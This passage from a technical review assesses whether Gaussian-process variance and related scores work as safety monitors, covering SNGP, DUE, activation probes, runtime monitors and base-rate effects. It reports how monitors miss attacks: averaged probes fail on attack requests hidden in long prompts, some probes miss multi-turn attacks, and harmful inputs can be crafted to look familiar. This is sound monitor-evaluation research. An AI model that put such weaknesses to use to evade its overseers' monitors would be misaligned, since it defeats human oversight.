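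Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduces the overfitting, and that a fully Bayesian treatment, which also keeps a distribution over the network's weights, can remove it. Wilson and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise poorly. They suggest, among other things, using a modified likelihood or pre-training the network and then freezing it. Freezing prevents the Gaussian process from distorting the features, but the network may already have collapsed them during pre-training.

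### Keeping distances between two limits

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, argue that a classifier needs to measure how far an input is from its training data. If labels outside the training domain could follow any distribution, then under common scoring rules such as log loss, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss there gives every class the same probability. To make that prediction, the classifier has to detect that the input is outside the domain. They concede that equal probabilities are too cautious when an unfamiliar class resembles a known one, as a pickup truck resembles a truck.

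Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the network's output layer with a Gaussian process and constrains the layers below it. The aim of the constraint is to keep feature distances between two limits:

**L₁|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂|x − x′|, with L₁ > 0.**

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps a trivial change, such as slight pixel noise, from moving a familiar input far in feature space.

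The method relies on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its own input x. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the correction by at most α times that distance, with α below 1. The correction can then cancel only part of the movement, so the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. After M blocks, the limits are

L₁ = (1 − α)^M and L₂ = (1 + α)^M.

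SNGP controls α with spectral normalisation. At each training step, it estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit c, SNGP scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c. A ReLU never increases distances, so a correction made of one weight matrix followed by a ReLU can stretch them by at most a factor of c.

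The resulting guarantee is weak for deep networks. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, distances could shrink by a factor of 4,096 or grow by a factor of 130. With α = 0.1, they could shrink to 0.28 times their original size or grow by a factor of 3.1, but each block can then change its input only slightly, which limits what the network can learn.

In practice, researchers often choose c by its effect on accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The proof gives a positive lower limit only when α is below 1, so it does not rule out collapse in their network. They also found that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales features, stretched distances by factors of up to about 12 in trained networks. SNGP does not constrain these layers, so van Amersfoort and colleagues extended spectral normalisation to cover them.

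No constraint can eliminate collapse if the network reduces the number of dimensions. A small CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, while the network in van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests outputs 640 features. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every sphere in the input space has a pair of opposite points to which a continuous map from the larger space to the smaller one gives identical features. At best, such pairs are images nobody will ever submit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks cannot achieve strict preservation, and aim for approximate preservation.

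A network that kept all distances exactly would add nothing, because a stationary kernel on its features would give the same variance as one on the raw pixels. Liu and colleagues define distance awareness in terms of a meaningful distance, such as similarity of meaning between sentences, but spectral normalisation limits changes in the Euclidean distance between the network's numerical inputs. It can preserve useful differences that were already large in the input, but it does not distinguish them from irrelevant ones.

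Van Amersfoort and colleagues discuss two alternatives. A penalty on the network's gradients discourages both collapse and excessive stretching but does not rule them out, and it can make training unstable. A reversible network can guarantee limits on both, but it needs much more memory and may be hard to train.

### Random features and inducing points

Exact Gaussian process inference is too slow for most networks' training sets, and the choice of approximation affects the variance far from the data. SNGP approximates the squared exponential kernel with random features. It computes

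φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b),

where W and b are random and fixed, the cosine applies to each coordinate, and D is 1,024 in the image experiments. The dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) is close to the kernel value. The Gaussian process then becomes a linear model with D unknown weights. If these weights have unit prior variance, the posterior variance for two-class problems is approximately

φ(x)ᵀ [I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(x),

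where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the classes for training input i.

In this formula, the variance depends on the training inputs and, through the model's predictions, on the labels. A training input that the model classifies with 99.9% confidence has a weight of only 0.001, compared with 0.25 for one classified with 50% confidence. Fifty thousand examples at 99.9% confidence reduce the variance about as much as 50 regression labels with unit noise variance. A network trained until it is nearly certain can therefore leave more variance at familiar inputs than the size of its training set suggests.

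Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that if a model has finitely many weights, enough data will eventually determine them all, leaving no variance anywhere. In their one-dimensional regression example, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between the training data was large with 1,000 training points but very small with a million. Random features for a Matérn kernel have the same weakness, because a finite sum of cosines is analytic even though the exact process is not.

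An extreme case is a regression with a noise variance of 0.1 and 50,000 training inputs so far apart that they are all uncorrelated under the exact kernel. The exact variance ratio is 0.091 at a training input and 1 at an unrelated new one. With 1,024 random features, the ratios are almost equal, at about 0.0020 and 0.0021. The difference shrinks less with real features because they cluster.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), uses inducing points instead. These are m artificial inputs in feature space, whose positions training adjusts so that the function's values there summarise the full dataset. The approximate variance is

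k(x, x) − k_mᵀ K_m⁻¹ (K_m − S) K_m⁻¹ k_m,

where k_m holds the covariances between f(x) and the values at the inducing points, K_m is the prior covariance matrix of those values, and S is their fitted posterior covariance. With a stationary kernel whose correlation falls to zero, k_m vanishes far from the inducing points and the variance returns to its prior value, however large the training set.

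For CIFAR-10, DUE used only ten inducing points, which ended up near the clusters formed by the ten classes. Its variance therefore roughly measures distance from the ten class centres and contains little information about individual training images.

### How much each part helps

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately. The table gives the AUROC for three pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, averaged over ten training runs. For the last pair, they trained the language model BERT to recognise 150 kinds of user request, then tested it on requests of those kinds and others.

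| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Known against unknown requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten ordinary networks | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 |

On images, the improvement comes from the Gaussian process, and spectral normalisation adds nothing measurable. The image network has residual connections, which may be enough to prevent serious collapse on these datasets. On text, each part helps, and the combination slightly outperforms an ensemble that needs ten times as many forward passes. But the text model, BERT, is far smaller than current language models, and detecting requests of an unknown kind tests a much narrower range of inputs than a general assistant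 receives.

The image results also provide little evidence about the variance. Liu and colleagues scored each image by the probability of its most likely class, which the variance affects only indirectly. Using the overall size of the class scores instead raised SNGP's AUROC on house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984. The posterior mean returns to zero far from the data, so a detector can flag an unfamiliar input by its small class scores, without using the variance.

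Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger effect from constraining the network. An earlier deep kernel method scored 0.498 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, no better than chance, and 0.959 with a constrained network. However, they also replaced VGG-19, which has no residual connections, with a Wide ResNet, so spectral normalisation may explain little of the gain. They scored inputs by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, again not by the variance.

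In the same set of tests, DUE scored 0.958, SNGP 0.940, an ordinary network 0.932 and an ensemble of five 0.967. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.960 for SNGP on this pair of datasets. The two groups' results for SNGP differ by as much as the methods differ within either study.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE on about 750 records from an infant health programme to predict how much a treatment would help each child. The model referred the cases with the highest variance to an expert. When it referred 10% of cases, the error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred the same share at random. With a larger shift between training and test patients, and half the cases referred, the error was 1.05, compared with 1.63 with random referral. These results are more relevant to a safety monitor than a test that separates photographs from house numbers, because they measure whether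 high variance identified wrong predictions.

### Shifted and similar inputs

In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) compared methods that estimate uncertainty in a single forward pass. They found that these methods detected out-of-distribution data well but were poorly calibrated as inputs shifted continuously away from familiar data. They consider this poor calibration a serious obstacle to practical use.

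Liu and colleagues' figures fit this criticism, although SNGP improves on an ordinary network. SNGP's expected calibration error rose from 0.017 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.099 on artificially corrupted ones, compared with 0.153 for the ordinary network on the corrupted images. Nearly all of the improvement under corruption again came from the Gaussian process, which had an error of 0.100 without spectral normalisation.

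*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for satellite images. It tests classifiers built on large pre-trained models as artificial cloud covers more of the image. A Gaussian process on the pre-trained features roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, barely changed the calibration error of one group of models (0.400 before and 0.403 after), and ensembles helped only partly. None of the three methods restored good calibration.

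Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are still hard to detect. Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, show that a ResNet-18 image classifier with a standard sparse Gaussian process gave heavily overlapping scores to familiar CIFAR-100 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this partly to an overly simple approximate posterior, but collapsed features or the similarity between the datasets would have the same effect. On the same pair of datasets, Liu and colleagues' SNGP had an AUROC of 0.798, barely above the ordinary network's 0.795.

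Lin and colleagues' own detector combines a layer's activations with their gradients and measures how much of the result lies outside a learned subspace, instead of using the variance. They prove that this score perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs under one condition, but say they cannot rigorously establish that condition because the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown during training.

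### One Gaussian process per class

Chen and colleagues developed a detector that leaves the trained classifier unchanged. They take 32 features from an intermediate layer and fit a separate Gaussian process for each class, so each class can have its own length scales. Each process is trained only on images of its class, and learns to reproduce the score that the network gives that class before the softmax. Because the processes have no noise term, their variance is zero at their training points, so Chen and colleagues set the alarm threshold using held-out familiar images.

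For a new image, the detector uses the process of the class that the network predicts. It compares the predictive distribution for the new image with those for the held-back images, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the new image has mean μ′ and variance v′, and a familiar one has mean μ and variance v, the divergence is

½ log(v/v′) + [v′ + (μ′ − μ)²]/(2v) − ½.

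The detector's score is the average over the held-back images. Chen and colleagues print the formula without the ½ before the logarithm. If their code also omits it, the score is lowest when the new image has twice the familiar variance, so a modest rise in variance makes an image look more familiar.

Even with the correct formula, a high score does not imply a high variance. Suppose the variance on familiar images is 0.25. A new image with the same mean and four times the variance scores 0.8, while one with the same variance and a mean that differs by 2 scores 8. The mean is around 10 on familiar images and falls towards zero far from the data, so the change in the mean may account for most of a high score.

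Chen and colleagues' theorem is meant to guarantee an alarm once a new input's features are far enough from the training features of the predicted class. Besides the sign error in its derivation, the theorem is limited to distances between features, so it doesn't guarantee an alarm if the network maps an unfamiliar input close to those training features. To reduce that risk, Chen and colleagues recommend using as many features as possible while the Gaussian processes still match the network's accuracy.

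Tests of the detector used the MNIST digits and ten classes from ImageNet. Familiar images are the positive class here, so a true positive rate of 95% means that about 5% of familiar images raise a false alarm. The table gives results at that true positive rate.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Unfamiliar images flagged | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 76% | 0.86 |
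| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers or ImageNet | 100% | 0.98 |
| ImageNet classes | Scenes (LSUN-C) | 51% | 0.73 |
| ImageNet classes | Textures | 42% | 0.68 |
| ImageNet classes | Scenes (LSUN-R) | 37% | 0.66 |
| ImageNet classes | Scenes (iSUN) | 34% | 0.64 |
| ImageNet classes | Places | 31% | 0.63 |
| ImageNet classes | House numbers | 18% | 0.56 |

The detector works well when the familiar images are simple digits, but when they come from ImageNet classes, it misses about half or more of the unfamiliar images in every test. It does worst on images of house numbers, which look nothing like most photographs.

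In every row, the AUROC reported for the detector equals the average of the share of familiar images it accepts and the share of unfamiliar images it flags at a single threshold. The usual AUROC, the area under the full curve, would probably be larger. The figures for at least two competing methods do not follow this formula, so the AUROC columns are not comparable.

Some of the competitors' results are also suspicious. With ImageNet classes, the energy score, which depends on the sum of the exponentials of the class scores, had an AUROC between 0.02 and 0.09. Its AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers means that it separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 0.98, far above the Gaussian process's 0.56. The energy score had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 with MNIST, so the researchers may have used the wrong sign in the ImageNet test. That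 test is therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian process is better.

### Gaussian process probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether the model represents some concept. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces the usual linear classifier with a Gaussian process, so that the probe also estimates its uncertainty from limited data. The method needs only activations and a few labelled examples, not the model's training data or gradients.

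The kernel is a version of cosine similarity. Each activation vector a gains an extra coordinate equal to 1, and the kernel is the prior variance multiplied by the cosine of the angle between two extended vectors:

k(a, a′) = v (a·a′ + 1) / √((|a|² + 1)(|a′|² + 1)).

Wang and colleagues intend the prior variance to be the same for every input, as it is in this formula. But their printed equation mistakenly has |a| instead of |a|², which would make the prior variance grow with the length of the activation vector.

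Even with the correct formula, the variance does not return to its prior value as inputs get farther from the training data. Suppose the probe has one noise-free example whose activation vector has length 10. A vector in the same direction but 100 times as long has a variance ratio of about 0.01, and the ratio stays near that value for even longer vectors. A vector of length 10 in the opposite direction has a ratio of 0.04. The zero vector, which is closer to the example than either, has a ratio of 0.99.

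With several noise-free examples, the variance ratio equals the squared sine of the angle between the new extended vector and the subspace spanned by the examples. The score therefore measures how much of the new activation lies outside the directions covered by the examples. The score works best with few examples and many features. Once the number of linearly independent examples reaches the number of features plus one, the noise-free variance is zero for every input.

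Labels affect the variance in this probe because it represents each concept with two Gaussian processes and gives them different noise levels depending on the label. With Wang and colleagues' settings, two positive examples with identical activations give a variance ratio of 0.18 at that point, while one positive and one negative example give 0.07. The probe therefore treats contradictory labels as more informative than matching ones.

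To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Wang and colleagues measured familiarity by the negative posterior variance. They tested this on simple computer-generated shapes and on ten pairs of ImageNet categories, such as dogs and cats, using activations from two image models. The probe performed about as well as the best competing method in each test and needed few examples. But all the unfamiliar inputs were images of uniform random noise, which is an easy test. The experiments did not test whether a probe trained on dogs and cats would also flag a photograph of a lorry as unfamiliar, as it should.

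### Comparison with simpler distance scores

Operators can measure unfamiliarity from a network's features without a Gaussian process. One common score is the distance from a new feature vector to its nearest training neighbour. Another is the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, which divides the difference along each principal direction by the standard deviation of the training features in that direction. Many detectors compute this distance for each class separately and take the smallest.

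The Mahalanobis distance is closely related to posterior variance. With a linear kernel on centred features z, the posterior variance is

(s²/n) · zᵀ(Σ + (s²/n)I)⁻¹z,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the n training feature vectors. Apart from the small term added to Σ and the constant in front, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Wang and colleagues note the similarity to their probe's variance, and suggest that the Mahalanobis score did worse in their tests because the covariance matrix is degenerate when there are fewer examples than features. The added term s²/n solves that problem, and a practitioner can include it without using a Gaussian process.

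With a stationary kernel and one training point, the variance ranks inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbour distance does. The two rankings differ when several training points affect the variance. As the earlier example showed, the variance is much lower between two training points than beyond the edge of the data, even at the same nearest-neighbour distance.

The Mahalanobis distance can fail when the data are not roughly elliptical. If the training features form a ring, the distance is smallest at the empty centre, so the centre is rated the most familiar point. The nearest-neighbour distance and the variance under a stationary kernel with a suitable length scale both mark the centre as unfamiliar.

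The next table gives the approximate number of multiplications each score needs per image, in addition to the network's own. The counts are for 50,000 training images, 640 features and a nearest-neighbour search through every training image.

| Score | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|
| Variance with 10 inducing points | Under 10,000 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one shared covariance matrix | 0.4 million |
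| Variance with 1,024 random features | 1.7 million |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 32 million |
| Exact posterior variance | 2.5 billion |

Approximate Gaussian processes add little computing time. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the original SNGP paper, reports only a small increase in prediction time, and training DUE on CIFAR-10 took about 3% longer than training an ordinary network. Design is the greater burden, because SNGP and DUE require the operator to train the network with extra constraints, whereas the simpler scores work on any trained network. A Gaussian process on frozen features avoids retraining, but it still needs a kernel, a length scale and usually an approximation, and a poor choice of any of them can make it miss unfamiliar inputs.

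An advantage of the Gaussian process is that its variance comes from the same model as the prediction. The variance can lower a classifier's confidence or, as in the medical test, estimate the uncertainty of a difference between two predictions, which a distance score cannot do by itself. The evidence for a Gaussian process is much weaker when an alarm only has to rank inputs by unfamiliarity. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the Mahalanobis distance flagged more unfamiliar images than the Gaussian process on five of the six datasets, including 65% of house numbers against 18%. The comparison unfairly favoured the Mahalanobis distance, because the researchers set its threshold using labelled OOD images. All these scores are vulnerable to feature collapse, because they are computed only from the information the network has kept.

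## Whether unfamiliar inputs are unsafe inputs

A detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs would still be a poor safety monitor if unfamiliar inputs were mostly harmless. The argument for a variance alarm needs four premises:

1. The posterior variance returns to its prior value far from the training data.
2. The network's features preserve the distances that matter.
3. Unsafe inputs lie far from the training data.
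4. Safe inputs lie near it.

With a Matérn kernel and a fixed training set, the variance returns to the prior variance far from the data. Feature collapse limits how well real networks preserve distances between inputs. Whether claims about where safe and unsafe inputs lie are true depends on the inputs a system receives, so a better kernel cannot make them true.

Suppose the variance and the features work perfectly, so the alarm flags exactly the inputs that lie far from the training data. Its detection rate is the share of unsafe inputs that are far away, and its false alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that are far away. An operator can estimate both shares from labelled examples.

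Whether an unfamiliar input is unsafe depends on what "unsafe" means. For a model that steers a car or reads a scan, an input is unsafe if the model gets it wrong and someone could be hurt as a result. Models make fewer mistakes on familiar inputs, so distance from the training data has some value as a warning. For a chatbot, a request may be unsafe because a correct answer would help someone do harm. A familiar request of this kind is no safer, because a model gives its most competent help on subjects well covered in its training data.

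### Four kinds of input

| Input | Example for a chatbot | Variance alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar and unsafe | A request for help with a new kind of attack | Goes off correctly |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | A request for a recipe in a new language, or a table in a new format | Goes off falsely |
| Familiar and harmless | An everyday programming question | Stays silent correctly |
| Familiar and unsafe | A request in ordinary words for help breaking into a network | Misses the danger |

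Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give three examples for a system that recognises European traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the system was built for. A rare European sign lies inside them but has few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign despite training on images of it. A variance alarm could flag the first two but would probably miss the third, because the posterior variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on whether the classifier learned their labels.

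Harmless and harmful requests can also be close together. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless test requests included questions about how a famous data breach happened and requests to check code for security flaws. These share most of their vocabulary with real attack requests.

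If a Gaussian process is trained on labelled examples of both safe and unsafe inputs, its variance is low near both, and only the posterior mean, which depends on the labels, distinguishes them. Fitting the process only to harmless requests would keep harmful ones out of its data. But the harmless requests would have to include ordinary security questions, and an attack request would still lie close to those unless the features separated the two. People can also craft harmful inputs to look ordinary, which lowers the variance where the operator needs it to be high.

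### What a classifier's features leave out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors don't measure what their users want to know. Feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are, and low confidence means the model cannot decide between the classes it knows. An input from a different distribution may have ordinary features and get a confident prediction.

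In one test, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to the posterior variance under a linear kernel, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network misclassified every dog, since it had no correct label to give. These unsafe inputs lay near the training data in feature space, although they looked clearly different to a person.

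Li and colleagues then asked how much of this failure came from the features and how much from the distance. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance, and treated its AUROC on held-out images as a ceiling. They attribute the gap between this ceiling and a perfect score to indistinguishable features.

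Irrelevant features keep detectors' accuracy below the ceiling by adding noise to the distance. To measure this loss, Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that worked best for detecting a given unfamiliar dataset. Across four networks trained on ImageNet, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the components that best revealed one unfamiliar dataset made the detector worse on others. A Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each feature has the same problem, because its operator does not know which features need a short length scale without examples of the unsafe inputs.

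Performance improved only slowly with model size. Indistinguishable features kept even the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision model trained on internet-scale data, more than 5% short of a perfect score when the unfamiliar images resembled ImageNet's. This shortfall is strictly a limit on linear classifiers, though Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any method that uses the features. If unfamiliar features formed a ring around the familiar ones, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while distance from the data would separate them perfectly. A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel could therefore beat the limit in principle, though the best of the six detectors they compared stayed below it.

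A detector can be less accurate when it doesn't use information about which direction unfamiliar inputs lie in. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. Scoring each input by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring it by its value, so that only large positive inputs look suspicious, gives 0.921. A variance alarm resembles the first score because it responds to distance in every direction and cannot use knowledge about any particular one.

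Some of the failures Li and colleagues report may not matter for safety. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, scores based on the model's confidence missed more than 90% of the unfamiliar ones. But one of those datasets uses the same task, and the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, in which case those examples did not need to be flagged.

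### Whether more data makes the variance useless

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes. If this uncertainty measured unfamiliarity, no input would then be unfamiliar, which is absurd. They illustrate the point with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of an image classifier. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a model with no uncertainty about its weights.

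For a model with a fixed number of weights, the argument is correct about the size of the variance. Under a linear kernel, the variance of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so a fixed threshold eventually flags nothing. The variance also stops affecting the predicted probability. However, the ranking of inputs by variance hardly changes, because the variance stays proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Li and colleagues' comparison concerns class probabilities, since the model without uncertainty has no variance to rank by. It therefore provides little evidence about an alarm that uses the variance directly and adjusts its threshold.

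The argument applies less to a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, because its variance at a fixed distance from the data never falls below a positive bound. More data lowers the variance at familiar inputs but not this bound, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can increase. The squared exponential kernel with little noise has no such bound, and neither does a random-feature approximation.

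The bound holds only while the distance stays the same. A larger training set usually covers more of the input space, so inputs that were once far from the data gain close neighbours. If a monitor's training data grow to include most of what people write online, they will also include text that resembles most harmful requests. The variance at those requests will then be correctly low, because they are now familiar.

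### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

If a monitor is meant to stop wrong predictions, a developer can test how well it detects the inputs a model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this task out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, and a perfect monitor would reject every input outside it. Scope differs from model to model, but the usual test of out-of-distribution detection ignores which model the monitor protects.

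One experiment simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the true labels for which images were familiar. In 18 tests where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case. It missed the rest because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. Results were worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, pixelated or brightened versions of familiar ones.

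The share of missed errors could be far higher in use, because it depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. One of the tested networks correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary test images. If 1% of its inputs showed new kinds of object, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch only 14% of its errors. It would miss the other 86%, which would occur on familiar images.

Safe inputs can also be unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the test images, the same network still classified 80.4% of them correctly. A detector that flagged every brightened image would raise false alarms on about four-fifths of them.

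The best score for flagging unfamiliar inputs can differ from the best score for flagging unsafe ones. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. The table gives the range of AUROC across both datasets and two kinds of network.

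| Score | Detecting the ruler or annotation | Detecting a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 0.725–0.771 | 0.522–0.621 |
| Highest class probability | 0.493–0.558 | 0.620–0.663 |

Distance was better than the other score at finding unfamiliar images but worse at finding wrong diagnoses, which neither score found well. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both, although this rejects more images. They also point to a weakness in judging monitors only by whether they catch errors. When they edited out the rulers and annotations, some correct diagnoses became wrong, so the classifier had been relying on those marks. A monitor that accepted the original images would score well on error detection, even though a ruler in another image might mislead the classifier.

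Training a monitor on past failures can work much better than measuring distance from the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a monitor for a vision system that finds people in photographs and sometimes misses them. The monitor learned from images labelled by whether the system had found everyone. On familiar kinds of photograph, it identified the failures with an AUROC of 0.929, while three out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543. On cartoons, paintings, bad weather and other unfamiliar kinds of image, it scored 0.803 on average, compared with 0.689 for the best OOD detector.

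Much of this advantage comes from the labels, which the OOD detectors did not have. The monitor also did not make the system safe on unfamiliar images. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of safe familiar images, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5% on familiar photographs, but only from 29.1% to 34.2% on unfamiliar ones. On sketches, two of the distance-based detectors did better than the trained monitor. Distance from the data seems most useful when the change is large enough to harm the system's performance on most images.

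### Monitors for aircraft and cars

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a system that locates the runway as an aircraft lands. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range the designers allowed. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are typical of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal features fall within boxes drawn around the features of its correct detections.

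The system made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images. The percentages below follow from the rates that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angles | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

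A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The check on image statistics, the purest test of unfamiliarity, did hardly better. The check on internal features was right nearly twice as often. Together the monitors caught about half the errors but rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily, which Dario and colleagues consider unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

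The check on image statistics did much better when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the system failed on 82% of images, and the check rejected all of them. Under the lightest noise, the check still rejected almost every image, although the system was right on 68%. They accept these false alarms because such noise should be rare in practice. Unfamiliarity became a good sign of danger as the corruption got worse, but a detector that reacts to the slightest corruption does not show how severe the corruption is.

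In driving, a monitor can often check a prediction against what happened a few seconds later. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, do this for models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. They found that prediction errors switch between a low and a high level even in normal traffic, so a single large error means little. Their monitor groups the errors into blocks and compares pairs of consecutive errors in each block with pairs from the training data. It adds up the differences beyond a set allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

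On three driving datasets, this monitor had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for two scores computed separately at each moment. It also has proven limits on the average delay before an alarm and the average time between false alarms. But it requires the true outcome soon after each prediction, and the operator of a chatbot rarely learns whether an answer helped someone cause harm.

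### Monitors of language-model activations

Kramár and colleagues' monitors are probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes learn from labelled requests instead of measuring distance from the training data, so they can flag harmful requests even when those requests are familiar. Their accuracy in new conditions depends on harmful and harmless requests still differing in the same way.

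That assumption failed badly on much longer prompts. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden in up to about a million tokens of code.

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest average over any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% |

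Averaging activations over the whole prompt explains most of the failure. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest average over short windows solved the problem without training on long prompts, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers could make this change because they knew what kind of shift to expect. The same probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

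A variance alarm would not have solved this problem on its own. If it used average activations, two prompts with the same code would have almost the same variance, even if only one contained the attack. Since all the training prompts were short, the alarm might well flag both. That would correctly warn the operator that the probe was working outside its training conditions, but the operator could not tell from the alarm which prompt was harmful.

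Other evidence on shifts is mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes fitted to one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, with the same language model. Describing each activation by its similarity to reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.753. The same change made no difference on average for probes that detect harmful content, which had an AUROC of about 0.78 either way.

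*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for the narrower task of detecting when a model confuses the relations between items in its prompt. A probe fitted once and then frozen detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. It kept that advantage in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed, and in five of the six when two of these changed together. These changes are mild and controlled compared with moving from short prompts to a million tokens.

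### When unsafe inputs are rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if unsafe inputs are rare enough. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unsafe, and the detector flags 95% of unsafe inputs and 5% of safe ones. Among a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 49,995 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged inputs, or about 0.2%, are unsafe.

The AUROC does not show this. If the scores of safe and unsafe inputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, these two rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. The same detector would be very useful where unsafe inputs are common. If they made up 20% of the total, as in the runway test, 83% of its alarms would be correct.

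If one input in 10,000 is unsafe, an operator who wants half the alarms to be correct would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. If the alarm is based on distance from the training data, only about one in 10,000 safe inputs can lie far from that data. A chatbot would not meet this condition if even a few users tried a new language or file format.

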